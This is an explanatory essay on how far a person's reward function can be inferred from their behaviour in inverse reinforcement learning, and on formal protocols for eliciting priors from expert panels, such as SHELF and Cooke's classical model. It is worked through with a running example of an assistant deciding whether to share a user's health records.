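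Tasks with several steps have further blind directions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues them for different kinds of data. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Say γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 on a staircase landing and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the landing adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving on the next move subtracts 5, which is 4.5 when discounted back to the step onto the landing, so the two cancel and the person behaves exactly as they would without the shaping.

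Another is redistributing reward between outcomes. If an action leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 3 and −1, and someone who maximises expected reward will act the same way under both.

With unlimited data of each kind, the following remains open:

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Shaping, redistribution, and any change in places the person can't reach |
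| Perfectly optimal demonstrations | All of these, plus any other change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the person goes |
| Noisy comparisons of short fragments of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and any change in places the person can't reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of short fragments | Rewards of impossible events, rescaling, and in some environments other changes that preserve order |

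Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones, because a person's error rate shows how much better one option is, not just which one is better. But as Skalse and colleagues point out, this extra information depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form. An auditor should therefore treat any conclusion about how strongly somebody cares as partly a product of the choice model.

### When the ambiguity matters

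Ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same decisions. Shaping and redistribution never change how policies rank in the environment that produced the data, but they can cause harm when the assistant uses the reward elsewhere. If a robot with a discount factor of 0.8 adopted the reward function with the landing in it, each visit would give a net reward of 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and the robot might keep stepping on and off the landing. In a building where the action leads to room X nine times in ten, rewards of 3 and −1 would average 2.6 instead of 1.

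Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that almost any change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, is enough. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1. Every reward function belongs to a group that fits the behaviour equally well, and in the new environment each group contains members a distance of 1 apart. A small change suffices because Φ can be as large as we like. In the landing example, setting Φ = 5,000 would make each visit worth 5 even with a discount factor of 0.899.

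This is a worst case over everything that fits the behaviour, and a prior assigns it a probability. A designer who thinks huge rewards are improbable must also think a huge Φ is improbable. But observing the behaviour can't confirm that belief, because it never changes the conditional prior within each group.

Skalse and Abate represent prior knowledge as a restricted set of reward functions, which must contain both the true reward and whatever the algorithm learns. Restricting the set can only reduce the ambiguity. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution no longer causes ambiguity, and if only a single transition carries any reward, neither does shaping. In Bayesian terms, the restriction is a prior that puts zero probability on every reward function outside the set, so it breaks Cromwell's rule.

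The bundled offers show how such a restriction can mislead. In the designer's table, w is 0, 1 or 4 and v is 1 or 20, so each of the six combinations has a different sum. Given enough bundled offers with varied benefits, the assistant would therefore infer both weights, although the data concern only their sum. If somebody's weights were w = 0.5 and v = 1.5, the assistant would become certain that both were 1, because the table contains no other pair that sums to 2.

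### Correlations decide what transfers

The designer assumed that w and v were independent, and the data could not have shown whether that was right. Suppose we keep the probabilities for each weight and change only how the two depend on each other. One designer might think that the people who care most about keeping their health records private all strongly object to cameras too. Another might think these people don't mind cameras at all, like patients who guard their medical files closely but have put cameras in their homes so that relatives can check on them.

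All three priors give v a mean of 1.95 before any choices. After Ana accepts three camera offers, they disagree:

| Where v = 20 occurs | P(v = 20) after three acceptances | Mean of v | Decision on the health-record offer | Mean of v if she accepts every camera offer forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often at every w | 0.05 | 1.95 | share | 1.95 |
| Only with w = 4 | 0.0002 | 1.003 | share | 1.00 |
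| Only with w = 0 | 0.071 | 2.34 | refuse | 3.11 |

For example, suppose v = 20 occurs only with w = 0. A person with w = 0 then has v = 20 with probability 0.05/0.45, or one in nine. The three acceptances raise the probability of w = 0 to 0.636, so the mean of v becomes 1 + 19 × 0.636/9 = 2.34.

More data makes the disagreement worse. The means run from 1.003 to 2.34 after three offers and approach 1 and 3.11 in the limit. A much weaker correlation can also reverse the decision, and few designers could defend independence precisely enough to rule it out. The decision reverses if 5.5% of people with w = 0 have v = 20, compared with 5% of those with w = 1 and 2.75% of those with w = 4.

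The second row can also mislead an auditor who compares the prior with the posterior to check what the assistant has learned from the data. The probability of v = 20 has dropped from one in twenty to about one in 5,700, even though Ana has made no choices about her records. The whole change comes from the designer's belief about how the two weights are related, but the auditor could take it as evidence that she had made many such choices.

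*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) suggests a principled way to choose such correlations. It proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, because people care about far more than they ever get to show. Hardly anybody has demonstrated an aversion to scorpions in the bedroom, yet we confidently attribute it to strangers because a scorpion threatens other things they value. On this account, the value of an outcome to a person is its intrinsic value plus the difference she believes it makes to other outcomes she cares about. If Miriam gets vaccinated against flu, for instance, we can infer that she wants to avoid flu and use that to predict her attitude to other ways of avoiding it.

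Suppose Ana minds both kinds of exposure only because strangers might learn something embarrassing, and she thinks a unit of health records is five times as likely to cause this as a unit of footage. Then v = 5w. The posterior mean of w is 0.365, so the mean of v is 1.83 and the assistant shares. If she thought it six times as likely, the mean would be 2.19 and the assistant would refuse. The designer therefore needs a prior over Ana's beliefs about leaks and over whether she minds disclosure for its own sake, and the camera offers provide no evidence about either. These questions may still be easier to answer than a direct question about v, because they concern causes and effects that people can discuss.

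The paper supports the proposal with examples and a formula but no experiment. The scorpion is an easy case, because almost everyone values bodily safety and agrees about what scorpions do, while people differ much more about medical privacy. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone smokes because they think it's harmless.

### When the person's rationality is also unknown

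So far, the assistant has known how Ana turns her values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. To favour the observer, they assume it already knows the person's whole policy π, which is what she would do in every state. A planner and a reward function are compatible with π if applying p to R produces π.

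Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof uses a planner that outputs a given policy π whatever reward function it receives. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the observer follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes that policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

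This is worse than shaping or rescaling. Rescaling doesn't change what anyone should do, and an observer can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity about a perfect planner's reward by watching it in many environments. Here the ambiguity remains even though the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

Impossibility results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual remedy is a prior that favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show why that remedy fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as short as any:

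| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana | An assistant that maximised this reward would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs Ana's policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She acts by reflex and wants nothing | do anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | She wants exactly what she does, mistakes included | copy her |
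| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ana does, 0 otherwise | She always does what she least wants | do anything except what she would do |

Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce π, because applying the planner to the reward function gives π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs consists of π plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to that minimum.

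Another pair flips the sign of every reward in the correct reward function and uses a planner that flips the signs back before planning as the correct planner would. It produces identical behaviour and is only a slightly longer program than the correct pair, but an assistant that maximised the reversed reward would work against everything Ana wants.

Ana's choice model has a reversed version, because σ(βu) = σ((−β)(−u)), where u is the value of an offer. The designer excluded the reversed version by making β positive and giving benefits a weight of +1. If the designer had instead given it a prior probability of 0.1, its probability would still be 0.1 after a million choices.

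Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the pair we would call reasonable is much more complex. They argue that it must contain a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to distort what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also point out that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour. The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program length. If the reasonable pair were only a few bits longer than the absurd ones, it would keep an appreciable share of the probability.

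The same arithmetic weakens the result about the reversed pair. If flipping the signs took ten extra bits, the reversed pair would have about a thousandth of the original's probability. Whether it takes ten extra bits or none depends on the programming language.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs normative assumptions, by which they mean assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation can supply. Examples are "Ana prefers larger benefits" and "people are more likely to choose what is better for them". Armstrong and Mindermann relate their result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be deduced from what is.

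*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes this argument against value learning in general. Someone who picks option A over option B may be acting on a deep commitment, on a whim or out of conformity, or may have misunderstood the options, and the recorded choice is the same in every case. Spizzirri argues that assuming the person has a utility function and estimating its parameters doesn't help, because that assumption is itself a normative commitment. If this is right, no prior over values follows from facts alone.

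The objection combines a factual claim with a moral one. Whether Ana misunderstood an offer is a question of fact, and her answer to that question would be evidence about it. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts throughout, and on that view a prior over Ana's values is an ordinary prior about something unknown. Going from "Ana values this" to "the assistant should act on it" requires a moral premise, but one can state and defend that premise separately. The factual part also requires an assumption about Ana's planner. To learn from her answer, the assistant has to assume that she usually tells the truth and understands her own mind.

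One reply to the impossibility result is that it depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for Ana's true planner and reward function, the right answer is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a notion nobody has made fully precise. But choosing a language because it makes the right answer short is another way of putting a normative assumption into the prior.

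A better reply is that people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A designer could try to elicit these assumptions and build them into the prior. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite work in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. When people disagree, the designer has to decide whose assumptions to use.

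The remaining reply is to learn the planner from data, starting close to noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt promising. Another result was less encouraging. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Even if the approach works, starting near noisy rationality is a normative assumption, though a mild one that most people would accept.

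Nobody can remove the normative assumptions from a reward prior, but a designer can list them for an auditor. Ana's designer made at least three: that β is positive, that benefits are good for her, and that an offer's value depends only on what is in the formula.

### How much a slightly wrong choice model matters

Most designers assume noisy rationality and hope that it is close enough. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that wrongly assuming noisy rationality did much more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked towards a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further off. An observer who assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

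Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the model of human behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They proved that when actions are continuous, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. They also proved that if the log-probability of each action curves downwards in the reward parameters by at least some amount c, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour.

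Their experiments agreed with the optimistic result. In small grid worlds, the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, the researchers modelled the play of ten volunteers, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model moved closer to actual behaviour.

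These results are limited in scope. Each task had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data could identify it, which excludes every blind direction described above. They also fitted the reward by maximum likelihood, without a prior. The guarantee can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 for the person and 0.95 for the model, their formula limits the divergence to 100, even though a divergence of 1 already means quite different behaviour.

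Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) dropped the assumption that the data identify the reward and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It also objected to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because rescaling can inflate that distance and because two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together but imply opposite preferences. On the paper's own measure, if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 out of 1 is possible, again because of shaping and redistribution.

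They also proved that under any continuous choice model, a small change in the observed policy can produce a large error in the reward. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between all policies, and Skalse and Abate note in their longer paper that assumptions about the true reward could rule such people out. Ruling them out doesn't avoid the results about discounting and transitions, although restricting the set of reward functions sometimes does. So they and Hong and colleagues disagree mostly about what a designer may assume. Small model errors look manageable if the data determine every weight, but nobody can guarantee this when some weights remain undetermined.

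A wrong value of β is harmless in the original environment, where Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. The ranking can be wrong for new offers. Suppose Ana's true β is 0.5 and her w is 0, but the assistant assumes β = 1. After many camera offers with benefit 2, it will settle on w = 1, which predicts her actual 73% acceptance rate. It will then turn down a camera offer with benefit 0.5 that she would have liked.

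More recent work models what people believe about the behaviour they are judging. In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the designer knows everything about the evaluator except the weights, the feedback determines the value of each course of events up to an ambiguity, which they characterise exactly. The ambiguity disappears if, for example, the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur, a condition that resembles the test on Ana's rows. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs that precisely.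 They show that a looser model can be enough, and tentatively suggest building one from a large pretrained model.

Mistaken beliefs can matter for Ana too. Suppose she accepted the three camera offers because she thought the footage would never leave her house. She would then have seen the exposure as 0 and been equally likely to accept whatever her w was, so the assistant should go back to its prior for w. If the designer believes that v = 20 occurs only with w = 0, going back to the prior also lowers the mean of v from 2.34 to 1.95, and the assistant shares the health records it would otherwise have protected.

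## Eliciting a prior from people with a formal protocol

The designer can't learn the value of v from Ana's camera choices, so it has to come from another source, such as people who know something about patients and their privacy. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed methods for turning people's knowledge into a probability distribution, a process called prior elicitation. They built these methods for quantities such as infection rates and sea temperatures, so a designer who uses them for reward weights is applying them to a new kind of question.

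### What the expert is an expert on

A statistician who asks an expert about an infection rate can assume the expert is trying to estimate its true value. Questions about values are more ambiguous. Suppose the designer asks a hospital's privacy officer how much it matters when a company sees a patient's health records. She might describe how much patients at her hospital care, how she would feel about her own records, or how much she thinks people ought to care. The designer could turn any of these answers into a number for v.

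| Question | Who can answer it | What could show the answer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What share of patients would refuse a benefit of 15 for one unit of exposure? | Nurses, registry staff, survey researchers, patients' groups | A survey, or records of patients' choices |
| What benefit would you want for one unit of exposure? | Ana | Her own later choices, if she ever faces such an offer |
| How much should a person mind the exposure? | Nobody with agreed authority | No measurement |

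To set the prior for a new user, the designer needs an answer to the question about patients in general. The designer can test that answer against evidence, but only indirectly, because a survey records choices or statements and the designer needs a choice model to infer v from them.

Ana's own report is better evidence about Ana, but Qiu and colleagues' flight study showed that people don't always choose as they say they will. So the designer should treat her report as data with its own error rate and use it to update a prior, which has to exist before she has said anything.

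A judgement about what people ought to value does the most damage when it enters the prior unnoticed. Suppose the privacy officer believes everyone should guard their medical files and therefore puts a probability of 0.5 on v = 20. The assistant will treat this as a forecast about Ana and refuse offers she would have liked. Even a survey showing that few patients mind wouldn't change the officer's view, because she wasn't making a prediction. Her judgement may still be a good reason for a rule, such as never sharing health records without asking. If it is stated as a rule, people can see it and argue with it.

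### Defining the quantity and choosing the panel

The best-documented procedure is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) illustrates it with a workshop O'Hagan ran for the UK Department of Health, where five experts estimated how common long-term illness would be among people over 85 in 2035.

The experts first have to agree on exactly what they are estimating. For Ana, v could be the benefit at which a randomly chosen new user would be indifferent to letting one company see their diagnoses for a year. "Randomly chosen" is important because an expert asked about "patients" may describe her uncertainty about the average patient, which is much smaller than the spread between individuals.

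O'Hagan also recommends splitting a difficult quantity into parts that the experts judge to be independent. His panel estimated only the percentage change in the rate of illness, because the current rate and the future population could come from existing data. The designer could split v into the chance that exposure leads to an embarrassing disclosure and how much a patient would mind that disclosure.

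The panel should also consider whether v and w are independent. If they aren't, the panel uses SHELF to judge the probability that the two weights are both above or both below their medians, which is 0.5 under independence. O'Hagan warns that there is almost no research on which questions about dependence people can answer reliably. He also distrusts standard joint distributions for more than four or five quantities, and a reward function can have dozens. For such cases he describes a shortcut from the European Food Safety Authority, which is to write down a best guess and a rough range for every quantity, vary them one at a time, and carefully elicit only what changes the result, which is v for the health-record offer.

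SHELF works best with four to eight experts who will listen to one another, and O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another panel member. Choosing people by reputation doesn't seem to help much. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) asked 76 people to forecast 14 quantities on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and the most accurate participants weren't those their peers had recommended. This supports using a mixed panel for v that includes patients, since someone who handles privacy complaints, for example, hears mostly from the people who mind most.

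### Training people out of predictable errors

Complaints also illustrate the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something more probable when examples come to mind easily. To counter this, SHELF has experts read a dossier of all the relevant evidence before the meeting and review it again during the meeting.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number mentioned. O'Hagan tested it on about 180 people in his training courses. He asked them for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those who got the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities to both. If the designer opens by asking whether v could be as high as 20, the question may raise the answers.

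Experts also tend to be overconfident. In some studies, people's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. One reason is that people can't tell extreme probabilities apart. In another of O'Hagan's experiments, participants gave an upper limit for the length of a taxi ride. The average was about 90 minutes, whether he first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of.

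The layout of the form can also matter, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next Olympics, one group gave "less than 60" an average probability of 0.077. Another group saw the same range split in two and gave the two parts a total of 0.104. The samples were small, but for Ana's designer a much smaller shift, from 0.05 to 0.053, would reverse the assistant's decision, so splitting "v above 10" into two boxes might be enough to reverse it.

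### From private estimates to one distribution

Each expert first works alone and chooses all the numbers herself. She writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of v, and the facilitator asks her to imagine that someone reports a true value just outside that range. If she wouldn't assume the report was a mistake, the range is too narrow. She then gives a median, which v is equally likely to fall above or below, and quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes makes her think about the whole range and gives her an anchor on either side of the median.

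The facilitator then reveals everyone's estimates and asks the experts to explain their differences, with reference to the dossier. Full agreement is unrealistic, so in SHELF the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan reports that his panels have always agreed on that. At this stage he also switches to asking for the probability that the quantity is above or below each of three chosen values, because otherwise the experts tend to haggle over a compromise between their medians.

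Next, software fits a standard distribution to the group's answers and the facilitator describes its consequences. O'Hagan's panel rejected one curve because it wasn't skewed enough and accepted another that gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2% in the illness rate. The experts knew that this broke Cromwell's rule but thought it harmless. For v, the feedback should include the mean, the probability of very large values and the predicted acceptance rates. The mean matters because the assistant will act on it, and the acceptance rates are what the experts can judge best.

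Finally, someone has to record the definition, the evidence, the private estimates, the arguments and the reasons for the chosen curve. O'Hagan admits that his own record doesn't explain why the panel kept one surprisingly low probability after he had questioned it. Documentation in ordinary practice is much worse. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses medicines for England's health service. Of these, 23 used expert opinion, for a total of 173 parameters, and only four gave specific details of the method.

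### Two curves for the same answers

Suppose the panel settles on a median of 1 for v and a 90th percentile of 5. The designer could match both values exactly with either a lognormal distribution, for which log v is Gaussian, or a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to v^(k−1) × exp(−v/s).

| | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 5 | 5 |
| Upper quartile | 2.33 | 2.60 |
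| Probability that v exceeds 20 | 0.0085 | 0.0006 |
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.92 |
| Decision on the offer with benefit 2 | refuse | share |

For the lognormal, ln v has mean 0 and standard deviation ln 5/1.2816 = 1.256, so the mean of v is exp(1.256²/2) = 2.20. The fitted gamma has a shape k of about 0.59 and a mean of 1.92.

Almost all of the difference comes from the tenth of people with v above 5, whom the panel's answers barely describe. Values below 5 contribute 1.12 to the lognormal's mean and 1.13 to the gamma's, while values above 5 contribute 1.08 and 0.78. The designer has effectively chosen between sharing and refusing by choosing which distribution to fit.

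Bockting and Bürkner (2025) describe *elicito*, a software package for fitting priors to expert answers, and point out that the answers typically leave many priors equally well supported. They recommend repeating the fit from different starting points and reviewing the range of results with the expert. If some of the priors look implausible to the expert, the designer should ask more questions.

The most useful extra question about v is what it averages among people above the 90th percentile. That average is about 10.8 under the lognormal and 7.8 under the gamma, and the assistant should refuse if it is above roughly 8.7. A nurse might have a view on that average, but she is unlikely to know whether the upper quartile is 2.33 or 2.60.

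SHELF's preference for quartiles makes this problem worse. O'Hagan has good evidence that people judge extreme percentiles badly, and a statistician with plenty of data can use it to correct the tails. But the assistant has no data on v and acts on the mean, which depends heavily on the tail. If the panel gave only the median of 1 and an upper quartile of 2.33, the lognormal's mean would still be 2.20 but the gamma's would drop to about 1.70, so the mean would depend on which distribution the software fitted.

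### How the protocols combine several experts

SHELF is one of several established protocols, which differ mainly in how they get from many opinions to one distribution.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Final distribution |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF | Private estimates, then a facilitated meeting | What the group thinks an impartial observer would believe |
| Cooke's classical model | None required | Average weighted by scores on questions with known answers |
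| Probabilistic Delphi | Anonymous feedback over two or more rounds | Average of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Private estimates, facilitated discussion, private revision | Average of the revised estimates, with or without performance weights |

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert answers these as well as estimating the quantities of interest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as bad as the expert's if her stated probabilities were right. For example, if seven of ten true values fall outside her 90% intervals, the probability of such a poor result is about one in 110,000. The information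 score is higher when her distributions are more concentrated. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off.

Experts' accuracy scores vary far more than their information scores, so accuracy mostly determines the weights. Across 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

### Whether the protocols work

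Most of the evidence concerns whether Cooke's weights do better than a simple average. Researchers rarely learn the true values of the quantities of interest, so they compute the weights from some of the seed questions and test the weighted average on the others.

Colson and Cooke review the dispute over these tests. Robert Clemen hid one question at a time in 14 studies and found no significant advantage for the weights. Lin and Cheng used the same method twice and reached different conclusions. Eggstaff and colleagues then tried every division of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 newer studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, and used 80% of the questions to set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended that analysis to 49 studies with 530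 experts and 580 seed questions.

| Test | Questions hidden | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | one at a time | ahead in 9 of 14 studies, not significant |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | one at a time | significantly ahead over 28 studies |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | one at a time | no significant difference over 40 studies |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | every possible division | ahead in 45 of 62 studies |
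| Colson and Cooke | 20% | ahead in 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | ahead in 42 of 49 studies |

Cooke objects that hiding one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of heads, another gives it 0.2, and it lands heads and tails equally often. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability she gave to the observed tosses, both have a weight of 0.5. Hiding one tail raises the first expert's weight to 0.8, so the combined forecast gives tails a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5, and the test then scores that forecast on the hidden tail. The objection is sound, but hiding 20% of the questions instead leaves only two to score each time when there are ten in total.

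The later results make it fairly clear that performance weights usually help, at least on Cooke's own score. They help by producing narrower distributions, which raise the information score enough to make up for lower statistical accuracy. Averaged over the 49 studies, statistical accuracy on the hidden questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Cooke's information score is also designed to be insensitive to the tails, so an expert could get a high weight despite estimating the tails poorly, and the tails determine what happens to Ana's records.

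There is much less evidence on SHELF. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which protocol is best, because a proper experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned, answering questions in their own field. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared the two methods on a single panel of three specialists in motor neurone disease, who answered ten seed questions alone and then as a group.

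| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF came first on the two scores that take the whole distribution into account, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. The squared errors aren't adjusted for scale, so questions with large answers dominate them. The comparison can't be used to rank the protocols because it had only three experts, two of whom had helped write the grant application for the trial. But as in the larger studies, combining the experts' judgments was better than picking one expert.

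Hemming and colleagues found the same with IDEA. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups and could check 13 of the 14 forecasts. Before any discussion, the average of a group's estimates had a median error score of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the median individual. For both groups and individuals, intervals meant to contain the truth 80% of the time did so 69% of the time. Discussion and revision improved the results further, but the study did not compare IDEA with another protocol.

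Delphi avoids the cost of a meeting but makes it harder to train the experts. O'Hagan reports that in the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at the probabilistic version, the experts received instructions by email, and their answers showed that they either hadn't read the instructions or hadn't understood them.

### Seed questions for values

To use Cooke's model on v, the designer would need questions about values with answers that someone can check. Some candidates exist for what a population values:

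- What percentage of patients at a given hospital opted out of sharing their records for research last year?
- In a survey due out next month, how many respondents will say they would refuse a discount in return for their prescription history?
- Of 100 users who received a camera offer with benefit 2, how many accepted?

The survey question best fits the advice, reported by Williams and colleagues, to prefer predictions over questions about the past and questions from the expert's own field over those from neighbouring fields. The camera question comes from a neighbouring field, and an expert could know how people feel about cameras without knowing how they feel about medical files. The opt-out rate depends on more than values, since many patients never see the form or leave the default setting alone, so an expert on hospital paperwork might score best on that question.

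Seed questions exist only where people have made choices or answered surveys, but a designer turns to experts for the weights that behaviour doesn't reveal. The expert's track record will therefore be thinnest on those weights. If there were many good seed questions about v, their answers would be data on v, and the designer would have less need for the expert.

The number of questions needed is another problem. Clemen suggested that the classical model probably needs more than ten. Williams and colleagues also cite Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

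The assistant could test Ana's report about herself by asking her to predict her answers to the next ten offers, then comparing her predictions with her actual answers. This would show how well she knows her own preferences about the kinds of offer she receives. No comparable test exists for judgements about what people ought to value, so weighting a panel's members by how well they predict opt-out rates gives none of them extra authority on that question.

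### When the experts disagree

Suppose two experts consider the designer's original table, where v is either 1 or 20. One gives v = 20 a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.12. The simplest way to combine these probabilities is to average them, which gives 0.065. The mean of v is then 1 + 19 × 0.065 = 2.24, and the assistant refuses to share Ana's records.

Another common method averages the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here the log-odds are −4.60 and −1.99, and their average of −3.29 corresponds to a probability of 0.036. The mean of v is then 1.68, and the assistant shares.

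For a quantity with two possible values, averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities and rescaling. Williams and colleagues prefer the ordinary average, partly because the geometric mean gives every expert a veto. If one overconfident expert assigned zero probability to v = 20, the combined probability would be zero whatever the others thought, and the panel would break Cromwell's rule.

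Unequal weights can also reverse the decision. The assistant refuses only if the more worried expert's weight is above 0.39 when the designer averages probabilities, or above 0.65 when the designer averages log-odds. The designer should therefore fix the rule and the weights before seeing any answers, or at least report the decision under both rules.

Averaging the experts' distributions is better than averaging their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either and lies in a region both experts had thought improbable. Averaging distributions is also better for point estimates: across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the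 averaged distribution.

### Disagreement isn't the same as variety

O'Hagan asks of any combined distribution, "Whose probability distribution is this?" In SHELF it belongs, at least notionally, to the impartial observer, whereas a mathematical average doesn't represent any person's beliefs. A distribution over values is also ambiguous, because a spread in v can mean that people differ from one another or that the experts don't know what people are like.

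The combined probability of 0.065 could mean that everyone agrees 6.5% of patients have v = 20. It could also mean that one expert thinks the share is 1% and another thinks it is 12%, with no way to tell who is right. For Ana's first offer, both cases give the same mean and the same refusal.

The two cases lead to different decisions once the designer learns about other patients. Suppose 20 of them turn out to have v = 1. If the share was known to be 6.5%, this is no evidence about Ana and the assistant still refuses. If the experts disagreed, this result favours the lower estimate, because the result has probability 0.82 if the share is 1% and 0.08 if it is 12%. The probability that Ana has v = 20 falls to 0.020, the mean falls to 1.37, and the assistant shares. A designer who keeps only the number 0.065 cannot make this update.

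A third possibility is that the experts know different people. One may work in a sports clinic and the other in a clinic for sexually transmitted infections. Both could be right about their own patients, and 0.065 would be wrong for both groups. Before combining the two estimates, the designer should ask which kind of patient Ana is. If the experts were instead saying how much people ought to mind, data about patients could not settle their disagreement.

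The same distinction affects the shape of the prior. In Williams and colleagues' trial, equal weighting produced distributions with two humps. They considered this implausible, because a diagnostic test has a single detection rate and there was no reason for it to be 0.8 or 1 but not 0.9. For v, two humps may be right if most patients hardly mind and a few mind enormously. A panel that tries to agree on a smooth standard curve could leave out the minority the designer most needs to know about.

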